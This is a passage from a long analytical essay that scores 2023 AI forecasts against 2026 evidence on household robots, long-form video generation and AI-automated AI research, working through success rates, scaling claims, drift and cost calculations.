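| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the first total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

The difference is much too large to be chance, and it shows that recordings of people can help a robot in new homes. The lower figure belongs to a model that started from random weights, although some reports implied it was the success rate of Figure's previous robot. The previous version, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model already trained on internet data. The trial therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual approach of starting from a vision-language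 model.

The success rates for whole chores also make the improvement look larger than it was for single objects. Suppose a robot tidies 14 toys and each is equally likely to go wrong. A 5% chance of tidying all 14 then implies an 81% success rate per toy, and a 40% chance implies 94%. Pretraining therefore cut the failure rate per toy from 19% to 6%, about threefold. Koetsier asks whether Figure could reach 95% success within a few more months. Tidying all 14 toys that reliably would require a failure rate of about 0.4% per toy, a further 17-fold cut.

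Figure published about four hours of video from the homes. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in the demonstration. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take more than seven hours, so the video can't include every attempt and isn't enough to confirm the success rate.

### A scaling law for robots?

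A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more data or compute. These formulas helped persuade investors to fund ever larger language models, because developers could estimate the results before spending the money. Generalist claimed a similar law for robots in 2025, and Figure later made its own claim alongside Helix 2.5.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that Figure trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data while keeping the model size and task data fixed. Each doubling of the Index data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. A curve through the first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the total range.

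This is encouraging but limited. Many curves can fit three points, so only the fourth really tested the law, and an eightfold range is small compared with the many thousandfold ranges over which researchers have studied language models. Figure also measured prediction error rather than completed chores. A small fall in average error might prevent many dropped toys or hardly any, depending on whether it comes at the moment of the grasp. To predict when robots will be reliable, Figure would need success rates at all four sizes.

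The company is spending as if the law will hold. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing power that it will start to install in the second half of 2027.

Two competitors drew less hopeful conclusions from Figure's home trials. One of them, Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday reports that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The tests differ because Figure counted four towels as one attempt. If each towel is equally likely to go wrong, Figure's 62% success rate corresponds to about 89% per towel. That is still about 12 times the failure rate Sunday reports, though Figure's robot was working in unfamiliar homes.

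The robot made two-thirds of the beds in homes it had never entered, so it can generalize to some extent. Nikolai Ensslen, who cofounded the motion-control company Synapticon, said the numbers prove that robots can't generalize by imitation. But his objection defines generalization as working every time, which confuses it with reliability.

### New robots and new tasks

A robot that can enter a new home may still need months of preparation for each new chore. Two other results from 2026 address this problem.

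Ai and colleagues had π0.7, which had learned to fold laundry on other robots, fold T-shirts on a robot for which they had no recordings of the task. It did as well as expert operators who steered the robot by remote control on their first attempts. This suggests that a company needn't collect data for every skill again on every robot. It doesn't show expert folding, since the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

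The model could also attempt unfamiliar tasks if a person talked it through them. In one case, the researchers coached it step by step to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the recorded instructions to train a planner that gives the same steps automatically. Coaching still takes human effort, but it is much easier than steering the robot's arms.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 can start a new task from a single demonstration. A person does the task once with simple hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then tries it with the objects in different positions, without any change to the model's weights. In another test, Generalist taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

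This is some evidence against Patel's view that robotics exposes a basic weakness in how models learn. But Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do. The robot must already be able to grip, because a twelve-second demonstration can only show it which task to do. 极客公园 also describes the ability as imperfect. The model's predecessor, GEN-1, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, so learned models can be reliable when the tasks are simple enough.

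### Who checked the results

All these numbers come from the companies that make the robots or models. They chose the tasks, the homes and when to publish, and nobody else has repeated the tests. GeekPark's writer thought the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats. Figure deserves credit for publishing its failures, since most robot companies release only short, edited videos.

Independent testing has only just begun. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a benchmark in November in which general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This directly tests Jay's idea that one general model could send commands to robots, as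 well as learning from notes. Artificial Analysis published a first version with physical robot arms in October. The November benchmark tests language models in simulation, so it can't confirm what Figure or Generalist reports about real homes and objects.

Rivière and Denain provide the best independent overview, although they too had to rely heavily on company data. In February 2026 they graded 14 tasks.

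| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Food delivery; carrying passengers through large buildings |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
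| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do well where they mainly have to move around or where a company can arrange the workplace to suit them. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and advise readers not to assume a robot can do this unless a test shows it. The Helix 2.5 trial tested such transfer seven months later.

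Robotics also has no index like Epoch's, so a lull in robot control could come and go without anyone being able to measure it.

### Reliability

At the 56% success rate from Figure's trial, a robot would complete five chores in a row only 5.5% of the time (0.56⁵). With a 90% success rate per chore, it would complete all five 59% of the time, and with a 99% rate it would do so 95% of the time. These calculations assume that every chore has the same, independent chance of failure. Real failures would probably be less evenly spread, as with software agents.

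A robot that succeeds 99% of the time may still not be reliable enough to work alone. Ambi's figures imply that its machines take about seven seconds per package, or roughly 500 packages an hour. Goldberg says that they drop a few packages an hour and that people then help. The machines therefore need someone nearby even though they succeed more than 99% of the time. In a warehouse, one person can look after many machines, but at home the helper is the customer or a stranger watching through the robot's cameras.

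Salvador (2026) concludes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and dependable housework. Rivière and Denain suggest that a large consumer market would open up if a robot costing about $20,000 could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. Robots already exceed that reliability on simple, uniform work. DYNA Robotics' model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

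Recovering from errors matters as much for robots as for software agents. In Figure's video, the robot failed to grasp the last item in a room, changed its angle and tried again. Some errors, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed by trying again.

### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots won't become dexterous by learning from video, because human skill with objects depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. In one experiment, a person with numb fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, even though they could see normally.

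Brooks also disputes the analogy with language. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and encode them, but no such tradition exists for touch. He argues that if companies train robots on video that leaves out the most important information, more of it won't make the robots dexterous.

Results from 2026 weaken this argument for some kinds of work. Helix 2.5 learned to fold unfamiliar towels after pretraining on recordings that showed what people did but not how hard they pressed. Physical Intelligence's robot turned keys in locks without a force sensor, though it was about five times slower than a person and had probably practised on those locks. Cameras can partly make up for missing touch, because a robot can see cloth wrinkle or an object slip.

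Companies are also adding touch sensors to the robots themselves. The Decoder reports that Figure's latest humanoid, Figure 03, has fingertips that detect forces as light as three grams and palm cameras that show objects the hand hides from the cameras in its head. Figure has demonstrated the robot taking a single pill from a box and pushing 5 ml out of a syringe, but has published no success rates. Figure's use of these sensors may even support Brooks's view, since the company evidently found touch worth the expense.

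Brooks is probably right about the hardest work, such as fitting flexible cables inside a crowded computer case, which no robot had attempted by February 2026. But he seems to have underestimated how much useful work requires less than human dexterity, and robots may not need human-like hands for that work. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010*, Goldberg discusses why simpler grippers often do better than human-like hands. They have fewer parts to control and fewer that can break.

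Wear is a serious problem for complicated hands and arms. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Figure redesigned the electronics in its robots' forearms and wrists after a trial at a BMW factory. Fixing a weak wrist takes longer than updating software, which can reach every robot overnight, because the new part needs months of use to show whether it lasts.

### Speed, computing and cost

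Robots usually take three to ten times as long as people to do the same task. Rivière and Denain argue that this is not the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer hours only partly make up for the slower pace. A robot working at a quarter of human speed does five hours' worth of human work in 20 hours, and would need to reach 40% of human speed to match a person's eight-hour shift. Speed matters less at home, where it is usually fine for laundry to take all afternoon.

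A larger model may be better at scene understanding, but it takes longer to run, and a robot that sends 200 commands a second has only five milliseconds for each. Running the model on board also uses battery power and produces heat, and the best four-legged robots already last only about two hours on a charge.

Some developers run the large model in a data center instead. Physical Intelligence announced a service of this kind in October. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that most early customers' applications ran this way and some had trouble with network connections. Delays are less harmful when the model outputs a whole stretch of movement at once, because the robot can keep moving while it waits. But in the meantime it can't react to a child who walks in front of it unless an onboard system is also monitoring its surroundings.

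For each new use, the service's customers still have to collect demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One company had a robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days of this. Another used the models in a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with no operator in its cab. Four days is quick for a business with engineers, but a household would not do that much work for every new chore.

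Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's robot at $130,000 and the price of 1X's Neo, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000. The cost of an hour's work depends mostly on how much the robot is used. The table assumes that each robot lasts five years and works at a quarter of human speed, and excludes repairs, electricity and supervision.

| Robot and use | Cost per hour of operation | Cost of work a person does in an hour |
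|---|---|---|
| $130,000 robot, 20 hours a day | $3.60 | $14 |
| $130,000 robot, 2 hours a day | $36 | $142 |
| $20,000 robot, 20 hours a day | $0.55 | $2.20 |
| $20,000 robot, 2 hours a day | $5.50 | $22 |

An expensive robot can pay for itself in a factory if it is reliable and lasts long enough. A home robot has to be cheap, and cheap robots have been less capable. When Rivière and Denain reviewed the home robot Neo, it had been shown watering plants, but apparently not autonomously.

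### The self-driving precedent

Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from a good demonstration to wide use. Google began its project, now Waymo, in 2009. By the end of 2010, its cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. Ten years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a service to the public in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles through June, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than the country drives in an average hour.

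Waymo's cars still mishandled rare situations after all those miles. On 11 November California barred them from freeways because several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one had no fix yet.

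If household robots were as far along in 2026 as Google's self-driving cars were in 2010, and progressed at the same pace, they would start working unsupervised for paying customers around 2036. There are good reasons to expect a shorter wait. Mistakes such as a badly folded towel are harmless, so companies can sell robots that fail fairly often. Developers can also start from pretrained models that did not exist in 2010, and warehouses and laundries can adopt robots one job at a time.

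Google's self-driving project started with cars that already worked and only had to replace the driver, but robot makers are still developing hands and wrists. Driving is also a single task with written rules, while housework is hundreds of tasks in different homes. Figure's robots failed 44% of their attempts at three of those tasks. Robots that do one or two chores fairly well could be on sale within a few years. A general household robot that needs no supervision seems likely to take much longer, perhaps as long as self-driving cars did.

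### Scoring the 2023 threshold

*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* forecast that Tesla and others would manufacture household, warehouse and factory robots at scale. Most of the details were right.

| Jay's guess for 2026 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots useful for some tasks, such as cleaning and sorting | 40 of Figure's humanoids at a BMW plant; learned models folding towels for commercial clients | Right for factories and laundries, mostly not for homes |
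| Expensive | About $130,000 for Figure's robot, though simpler humanoids cost $13,500 to $20,000 | Right for the most capable |
| Rare | Figure says it has built more than 350 of its latest model | Right |
| Not very reliable | 56% success in unfamiliar homes | Right |
| Manufactured at scale | Figure says it can build one an hour | Partly right |

If Figure built one robot an hour, day and night, it would make almost 9,000 a year, which would count as production at scale if it sustained that rate and found buyers. The 350 built by September are closer to a large pilot project.

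Full robot control had not arrived by December 2026, because no single model could do ordinary household or warehouse jobs in unfamiliar places without supervision. Warehouse machines were reliable enough but did only a few jobs. Helix 2.5 came closest in homes, but it needed a separately trained version for each of its three chores, and people had to be ready to step in.

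## Full video generation: length, consistency and cost

Generating video is easier than controlling a robot in one respect, because the output only has to look right and a user can delete the failures. The difficulty is length. By autumn 2026 the best models could produce 30 seconds of convincing video with sound in one go, but a feature film is about 180 times as long, and its faces, rooms and story have to stay consistent throughout.

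"Full" video generation could mean producing any of three things without human editing. The easiest is a coherent one-minute video, in which people and objects keep the same appearance throughout. A multi-scene short of about ten minutes is harder, because the same characters have to reappear in different places and the events have to make sense. The hardest is a feature film of about 90 minutes, which is the threshold for the full capability. In all three cases, software may plan, check and join the clips, as long as no person has to.

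### From noise to video

One second of video at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) and 25 frames a second contains about 156 million numbers, three for each pixel. Neighboring pixels and frames are usually very similar, so developers train one network to compress the video and another to turn the compressed version back into pictures. According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), Google counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video from the model of that name. If the tokens Google bills for are the ones its model uses, each token replaces about 11,500 of the numbers in the uncompressed 720p video.

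The model learns to make video by learning to remove noise. In the standard recipe, which *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) sets out, a computer mixes a compressed training video *z*₀ with random noise ε:

*z* = √*a* · *z*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · ε.

The value *a* is 1 for a clean video and 0 for pure noise. At *a* = 0.25, the mixture contains the video at half strength and the noise at 0.87 of full strength. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true ε. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it estimates, and repeats this until a clean video remains. The user's text guides every step. π0.7 turns random numbers into robot movements in a similar way.

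Attention keeps the parts of the video consistent. At each step, the token for a woman's sleeve in the fifth second can draw on the tokens for the same sleeve in the first second, and on those for the arm inside it. Some models include sound in the same process. *MAGI-2* (2026), from the Chinese startup Sand.ai, describes a model that puts text, video and audio tokens into one sequence, so that it generates lip movements and speech together.

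### Why length is expensive

If every token can draw on every other, *n* tokens have *n*² pairs. At Google's token count, an 8-second clip has about 46,000 tokens and 2.1 billion pairs. An hour of video has 21 million tokens and 435 trillion pairs. The hour is 450 times as long, so attention over it takes about 200,000 (450²) times as much computation.

The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to length. For one standard transformer layer, the number of operations is roughly

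24*nd*² + 4*n*²*d*,

where *d* is how many numbers represent each token. The second term is attention. With *d* = 5,000, attention already accounts for about 60% of the work on the 8-second clip, and the total for an hour is about 120,000 times higher. Even a minute takes 56 times as much attention as eight seconds. *Vorch-Director* (2026), a paper on generating long stories, says that a single pass of this kind cannot reach minute scale.

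Developers therefore generate long videos in sections, using only a limited memory of the earlier sections for each new one. The table shows how much this saves for an hour of video made from 8-second sections.

| What each section can draw on | Attention cost, compared with one 8-second clip |
|---|---|
| The whole hour at once | 202,500 times |
| Itself and the previous 56 seconds | 3,600 times |
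| Itself and the previous 8 seconds | 900 times |
| Only itself | 450 times |

The saving reduces the video's consistency. If a character leaves the room for two minutes and the model's memory covers only the last minute, the model has nothing to reconstruct the character's face from.

### Drift

Generating in sections also causes drift, the gradual loss of quality or consistency as a model continues from its own earlier output. *Pyramid Forcing* (2026) explains this by writing the probability of a whole video as a product:

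*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*_N) = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · *p*(*x*_N | *x*₁, …, *x*_N₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of the next piece of video given everything before it. During training, the earlier pieces come from real videos, but when the model generates a video, they are its own output and contain its mistakes. The model has had little training in continuing flawed video, so it makes further mistakes.

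A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the model corrects the errors it inherits. Suppose each section adds a new error of 1% and passes on *g* times the error it received:

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *g* · *e*ₖ + 0.01.

If *g* is 1, the error is 10% after ten sections and 60% after sixty. If *g* is 1.1, the error passes 100% at the 26th section. But if *g* is 0.5, so that each section halves the inherited error, the error never exceeds 2%. A model that corrected errors this well could extend a video indefinitely, just as an agent that repairs its mistakes can finish much longer tasks.

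Current models often fail to correct their errors. *Clean Forcing* (2026) reports that videos drift towards oversaturated frames without texture, often within seconds. According to *TokenTrim* (2026), fine detail degrades faster than overall structure, so skin may turn waxy before a face changes shape. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) also describes attribute drift, in which features such as a character's appearance gradually change. A video can also gradually lose movement until the picture freezes.

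One common remedy is to add a different amount of noise to each frame during training, so the model learns to continue from imperfect earlier frames. *Cycle-World* (2026) trains a second model to predict backwards and penalizes the main one for sequences that can't be reversed. It reports the best overall quality and consistency for 60-second videos on VBench, a standard set of automatic video tests. But real events often destroy information, so strictly requiring reversibility might discourage the model from generating them. For example, after a wave has washed over a drawing in the sand, nobody can recover the drawing from the last frame.

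*Clean Forcing* tested earlier remedies for drift on 50-second videos and found that none of them reduced it. It also isolated the error caused by flaws in earlier frames, and found that about 95% of that error was the same whatever random noise the model started from. A network can learn to correct a consistent error much more easily than a random one, and the paper's method makes this correction without changing the original model's weights.

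*Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* links growing errors to a collapse in the model's internal description of the video and finds limits to how much extra training data can help, so more data may not be enough. But these papers mostly study research models, many of which produce only 5 to 10 seconds at a time. Companies with much larger models had already reached 30 seconds, so the papers are better evidence about the cause of drift than about how long a video the best products can make.

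### Planning shots separately

Films cut to a new shot every few seconds, so generating each shot separately can avoid much of this drift. A language model can write a script and divide it into shots, an image model can draw each character and place, and a video model can generate each shot from those pictures. A fault in one shot doesn't spread to the next, since both start from the same pictures. A 30-second limit is already longer than most shots in an ordinary film.

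The main difficulty shifts from generating images to planning the film. A 90-minute film that cuts every five seconds has 1,080 shots, and the references have to cover every detail that matters, including which hand has the bandage and whether the window was broken in the previous scene. Anything the planner leaves out may change at the next cut. Full video generation therefore depends partly on long-horizon agents, which would have to maintain the references and check the results.

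### The leading models in autumn 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says the model can generate up to 30 seconds of video in a single pass, up from 15, and that users can extend a clip repeatedly to make videos several minutes long. Sand.ai's MAGI-2, released in November, has the same 30-second limit. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash could generate up to 15 seconds, up from 10 in the previous version, and cost 30% less, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026).

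| | Seedance 2.5 | MAGI-2 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single pass | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| With extensions | Several minutes | Not given | 30 seconds |
| Sound made with the picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference material | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio clips | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 audio clips | Up to 6 images for a character or subject |
| Price per minute at 1080p | About $26 to $43 | About $4.30 | About $6.20 |

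The Chinese prices assume seven yuan to the dollar. MAGI-2 costs 0.5 yuan a second, or about $4.30 a minute. The range for Seedance comes from two comparisons. 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) puts MAGI-2 at about a tenth of Seedance's price, while 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) puts it at less than a sixth. Google's model costs about $4.20 a minute at 720p and $12.50 at 4K.

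By November, built-in sound and clips of 15 to 30 seconds had become standard, though sound had been an afterthought a year earlier, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Quality was also rising quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people pairs of clips without saying which model made them, and converts their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 averaged 1150 across four categories, 152 points above the preview version released in August. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the newer model's clip about 71% of the time. Sand.ai had made the model four times larger and trained it on about three times as much data, so increasing scale still helped.

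These ratings measure which short clip people prefer, so they are weak evidence of whether a character would look the same after ten minutes. A model's rating also depends on the models it is compared with, so the ratings show a slowdown in progress less directly than a fixed test could.

In one demanding example, characters stayed consistent within a clip. 智东西's journalists, who had early access to MAGI-2, asked it for a clip of an astronaut floating through a space station during a video call with a daughter on Earth. Over 30 seconds and three changes of scene, the astronaut's face, blue suit and arm badge stayed the same, as did a baby photo clipped beside the screen and a red sticker on the girl's forehead. Google also reports less distortion during movement and cuts than in its previous model. Neither report includes a failure rate.

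### Ten minutes, and how much human work

The longest videos came from a system that combines several models. In October, the AI video platform Higgsfield raised its limit from one minute to more than ten after adopting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the underlying video model. But IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026) describes an agent that calls outside tools, including 3D modeling software, to keep characters and scenes consistent. The second account is much more likely, because generating ten minutes of video in a single pass would take 400 times as much attention computation as generating 30 seconds.

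Higgsfield has used the system to make teaching videos of more than ten minutes for its YouTube channel, which has nearly 500,000 subscribers. Higgsfield says this removed much, but not all, of the manual work. A teaching video also needs less consistency than a drama. It can switch to a new diagram at any time without confusing viewers, who don't have to believe that a character remembers an argument from an earlier scene.

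ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 with a short film "produced end-to-end" by the model. That description leaves out how many attempts people rejected and who wrote the story. ByteDance's sample prompts give some idea of the work left to people. One prompt for a 20-second Peking opera scene uses four reference images and describes how the camera and three performers move in three timed stages. A 90-minute film directed in that much detail would need 270 such prompts.

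People also choose which clips to show, so viewers don't see how often generation fails. The table shows the chance that every 30-second clip in a video is acceptable, assuming that each clip has the same chance of being acceptable and that the clips are independent.

| Chance that one clip is acceptable | One minute | Ten minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 12% | almost never |
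| 95% | 90% | 36% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% | 84% |

A person can work around this by redoing the bad clips, and software could do the same if it reliably detected them. It would have to detect errors such as a scar moving from one cheek to the other between scenes. If it could, a model that produces acceptable clips 90% of the time would need only about 11% more attempts than a perfect one.

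The price of generating video is no longer a serious obstacle to making a film. Ninety minutes at 1080p costs about $390 with MAGI-2, $560 with Google's model and between $2,300 and $3,900 with Seedance 2.5. Even if a director kept only one clip in ten, generating the footage with Seedance 2.5 would cost less than $40,000. But somebody would have to watch at least 15 hours of footage to choose the good clips, and then edit them.

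### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Prices that are low for filmmakers can still be too high for casual users. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people create short videos and remix each other's. It reportedly reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January it had fallen out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the last day for the app and 24 September for the service that let other companies use the model.

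Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes Sora as unprofitable and energy-hungry at a time when computing power was scarce. At Google's November 2026 price, making ten 10-second clips a day would cost $7 a day, or about $210 a month. OpenAI's costs were different, but few people would pay anything like that to amuse their friends. The same chips could run coding agents for companies that would pay. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) also cites stronger competition as a cause.

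Disney had agreed to let Sora users make videos with its characters and to show some of those videos on its streaming service. The deal was reportedly off after OpenAI announced Sora's shutdown, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. Even with the Disney deal, OpenAI did not consider Sora worth the computing power it used.

Sora's failure is good evidence that people soon tired of one app for short AI clips, but weak evidence about demand from advertisers, studios and teachers, who save money on every usable minute. Progress continued after OpenAI, one of the best-known developers, left the market. ByteDance doubled its clip length four months after OpenAI's announcement, and Google and Sand.ai were competing on price by November. OpenAI then returned in another role when Higgsfield adopted GPT-6 Astra to help plan long videos that other models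 could generate.

### Does realistic video imply an understanding of physics?

A generated video can look realistic and still be wrong. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in which leading platforms were prompted for particular dances, and none of the videos showed the dance requested. The test checked whether the models could produce the right movements. A dancer can do the wrong steps with believable weight and balance, and only someone who knows the dance will notice. The test predates the models in the table above, so newer ones may do better.

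Errors in physics can be just as hard to see. A ball dropped from two meters takes 0.64 seconds to land, or 16 frames at 25 frames a second. If a model's ball took 24 frames, gravity in the video would be less than half as strong as on Earth. Many viewers would see nothing wrong, especially if the lighting and the bounce looked good, but an engineer who used the video to design a catching robot would get the timing wrong. ByteDance says the sleeves in its opera scene follow real-world physics closely. Testing this properly would require measuring the sleeves' movement and comparing it with a real performance.

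Training rewards a model for estimating the noise accurately on average across many videos. A model can often do this by reproducing how similar scenes usually look, without learning the physical laws behind them. Learning those laws would reduce the error further in unfamiliar scenes, but such scenes make up little of the training data. A model might therefore correctly show balls rolling across a floor but fail to show how a ball rolls inside a spinning drum.

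Some models do seem to learn rules, though. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) describes a demonstration in which MAGI-2 received a picture of a 9×9 sudoku and generated a video that filled in the correct numbers. Sand.ai says it gave the model no solution steps and no help from a language model. Nobody can solve a sudoku just by making it look plausible, so the model must have represented at least some of the constraints between rows, columns and boxes. But the company's demonstration gives no success rate, and sudoku's few exact rules, which appear in many solved examples, are much tidier than the physics of friction or bending cloth.

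The evidence suggests that video models learn some regularities of the physical world but miss some important ones. To make a film, a model needs to learn only enough of these regularities to convince an audience.

### Video models as simulators

Drift is a worse problem for simulators than for films, partly because a simulator's user relies on the outcome. *ABot-World-0* (2026) presents a video model that runs as an interactive world on one desktop graphics card. Because the user can act at any moment, the model can't plan the whole clip in advance or look ahead to later frames. It has to continue from its own output for as long as the user stays, and it can't cut to a new shot to hide a mistake.

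Objects also need to stay consistent while they are off screen. If the user turns away from a chair and then back, the same chair should be there, even though the picture just before doesn't show it. Attention over the whole history would preserve the chair but takes too much computation, so developers have to decide what to store. World Labs has criticized interactive video for showing what a viewer would see and not what exists, and this criticism applies most strongly to objects off screen.

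When OpenAI closed Sora, it said the research team would continue to work on "world simulation research to advance robotics", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). If that research succeeded, video models would help make up for the shortage of robot training data. But a robot trained in a simulated world with half the right gravity or no real friction would learn the wrong movements, and making the video longer or sharper wouldn't fix that. So film-length video could arrive years before video models become reliable simulators for robots.

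### Scoring the 2023 threshold

| Grade, without human editing | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One coherent minute | Probably reached, by extending a 30-second clip once or through an agent; research models also generate 60 seconds |
| Multi-scene short of ten minutes | Partly reached: systems make videos this long, but people still do some of the work |
| Feature film of 90 minutes | Not reached |

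Jay guessed that in 2026 AI would make less than 60 seconds of realistic video before it looked strange, and that workarounds and human input would make longer videos possible. This was almost exactly right for a single pass of a single model, but probably too low for complete systems, since Higgsfield's agent can make videos longer than ten minutes. The guess would be clearly wrong if those videos stay coherent without anyone choosing or repairing the clips, but it isn't clear that they do.

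Jay's assessment of the guess has changed. In the comments under *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* in early 2025, a reader argued that video was moving faster than Jay had expected, since Google's Veo 2 could already show the same person across a cut and models would probably manage 60 consistent seconds that year. Jay agreed, writing "I definitely underestimated video." A year later, in a second review, Jay took credit for having "correctly downweighted video generation" compared with other forecasts of the time. The later assessment has proved more accurate, because the best single passes were still only 30 seconds long near the end of 2026.

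The same reader expected coherent feature-length video in late 2026 at the earliest, and more realistically in late 2027, because of limits on computing power. Jay accepted 2026 or 2027 but doubted that the plot and artistry would match a real film. The early date has almost certainly been missed. Whether the later one is met depends on which method succeeds.

To reach 90 minutes, a single pass would have to become 180 times longer. That is seven and a half doublings, which would take until 2030 even at one doubling every six months. Systems that plan shots separately need only a ninefold increase from ten minutes, and Higgsfield's last update raised its limit tenfold. Such a system could plausibly produce a 90-minute lecture or travel film from one request by late 2027. A drama would be much harder, because an agent would have to keep track of a thousand shots and recognize its own continuity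 errors without a person watching.

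## Whether AI research done by AI would prevent a lull

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower growth in compute would delay long-horizon agents by years, but their forecast leaves out AI systems that do AI research. If such systems found better training methods fast enough, progress could continue even after spending on chips levelled off. AI already does much of the routine work. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

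### The loop and its slowest part

A model writes code and runs experiments, the results help a company train a better model, and the better model does more of the same work. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three stages. First, a better model supplies more research labor. Second, that labor increases total research effort, though the chips available for experiments limit the increase. Third, the extra effort produces a better model. A weak effect at any stage slows the loop.

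Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out for parallel computing in the 1960s, shows how much the slowest part matters. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster, research overall would be 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster, and the other 20% of the work would take up most of the researchers' time. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, research would be only five times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in this way.

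In August 2026, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, although they were giving much more technical help and doing much more monitoring of training runs than before. This is weak evidence that they plan badly, since stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program. But research also requires choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment, and people at OpenAI still made those choices.

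Research also involves waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 50 of them working and 50 waiting. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the 50 working days shrink to 14, but the project still takes 64 days, so it is only 1.6 times faster. The researchers could start a second project while they wait, but it would need chips too.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

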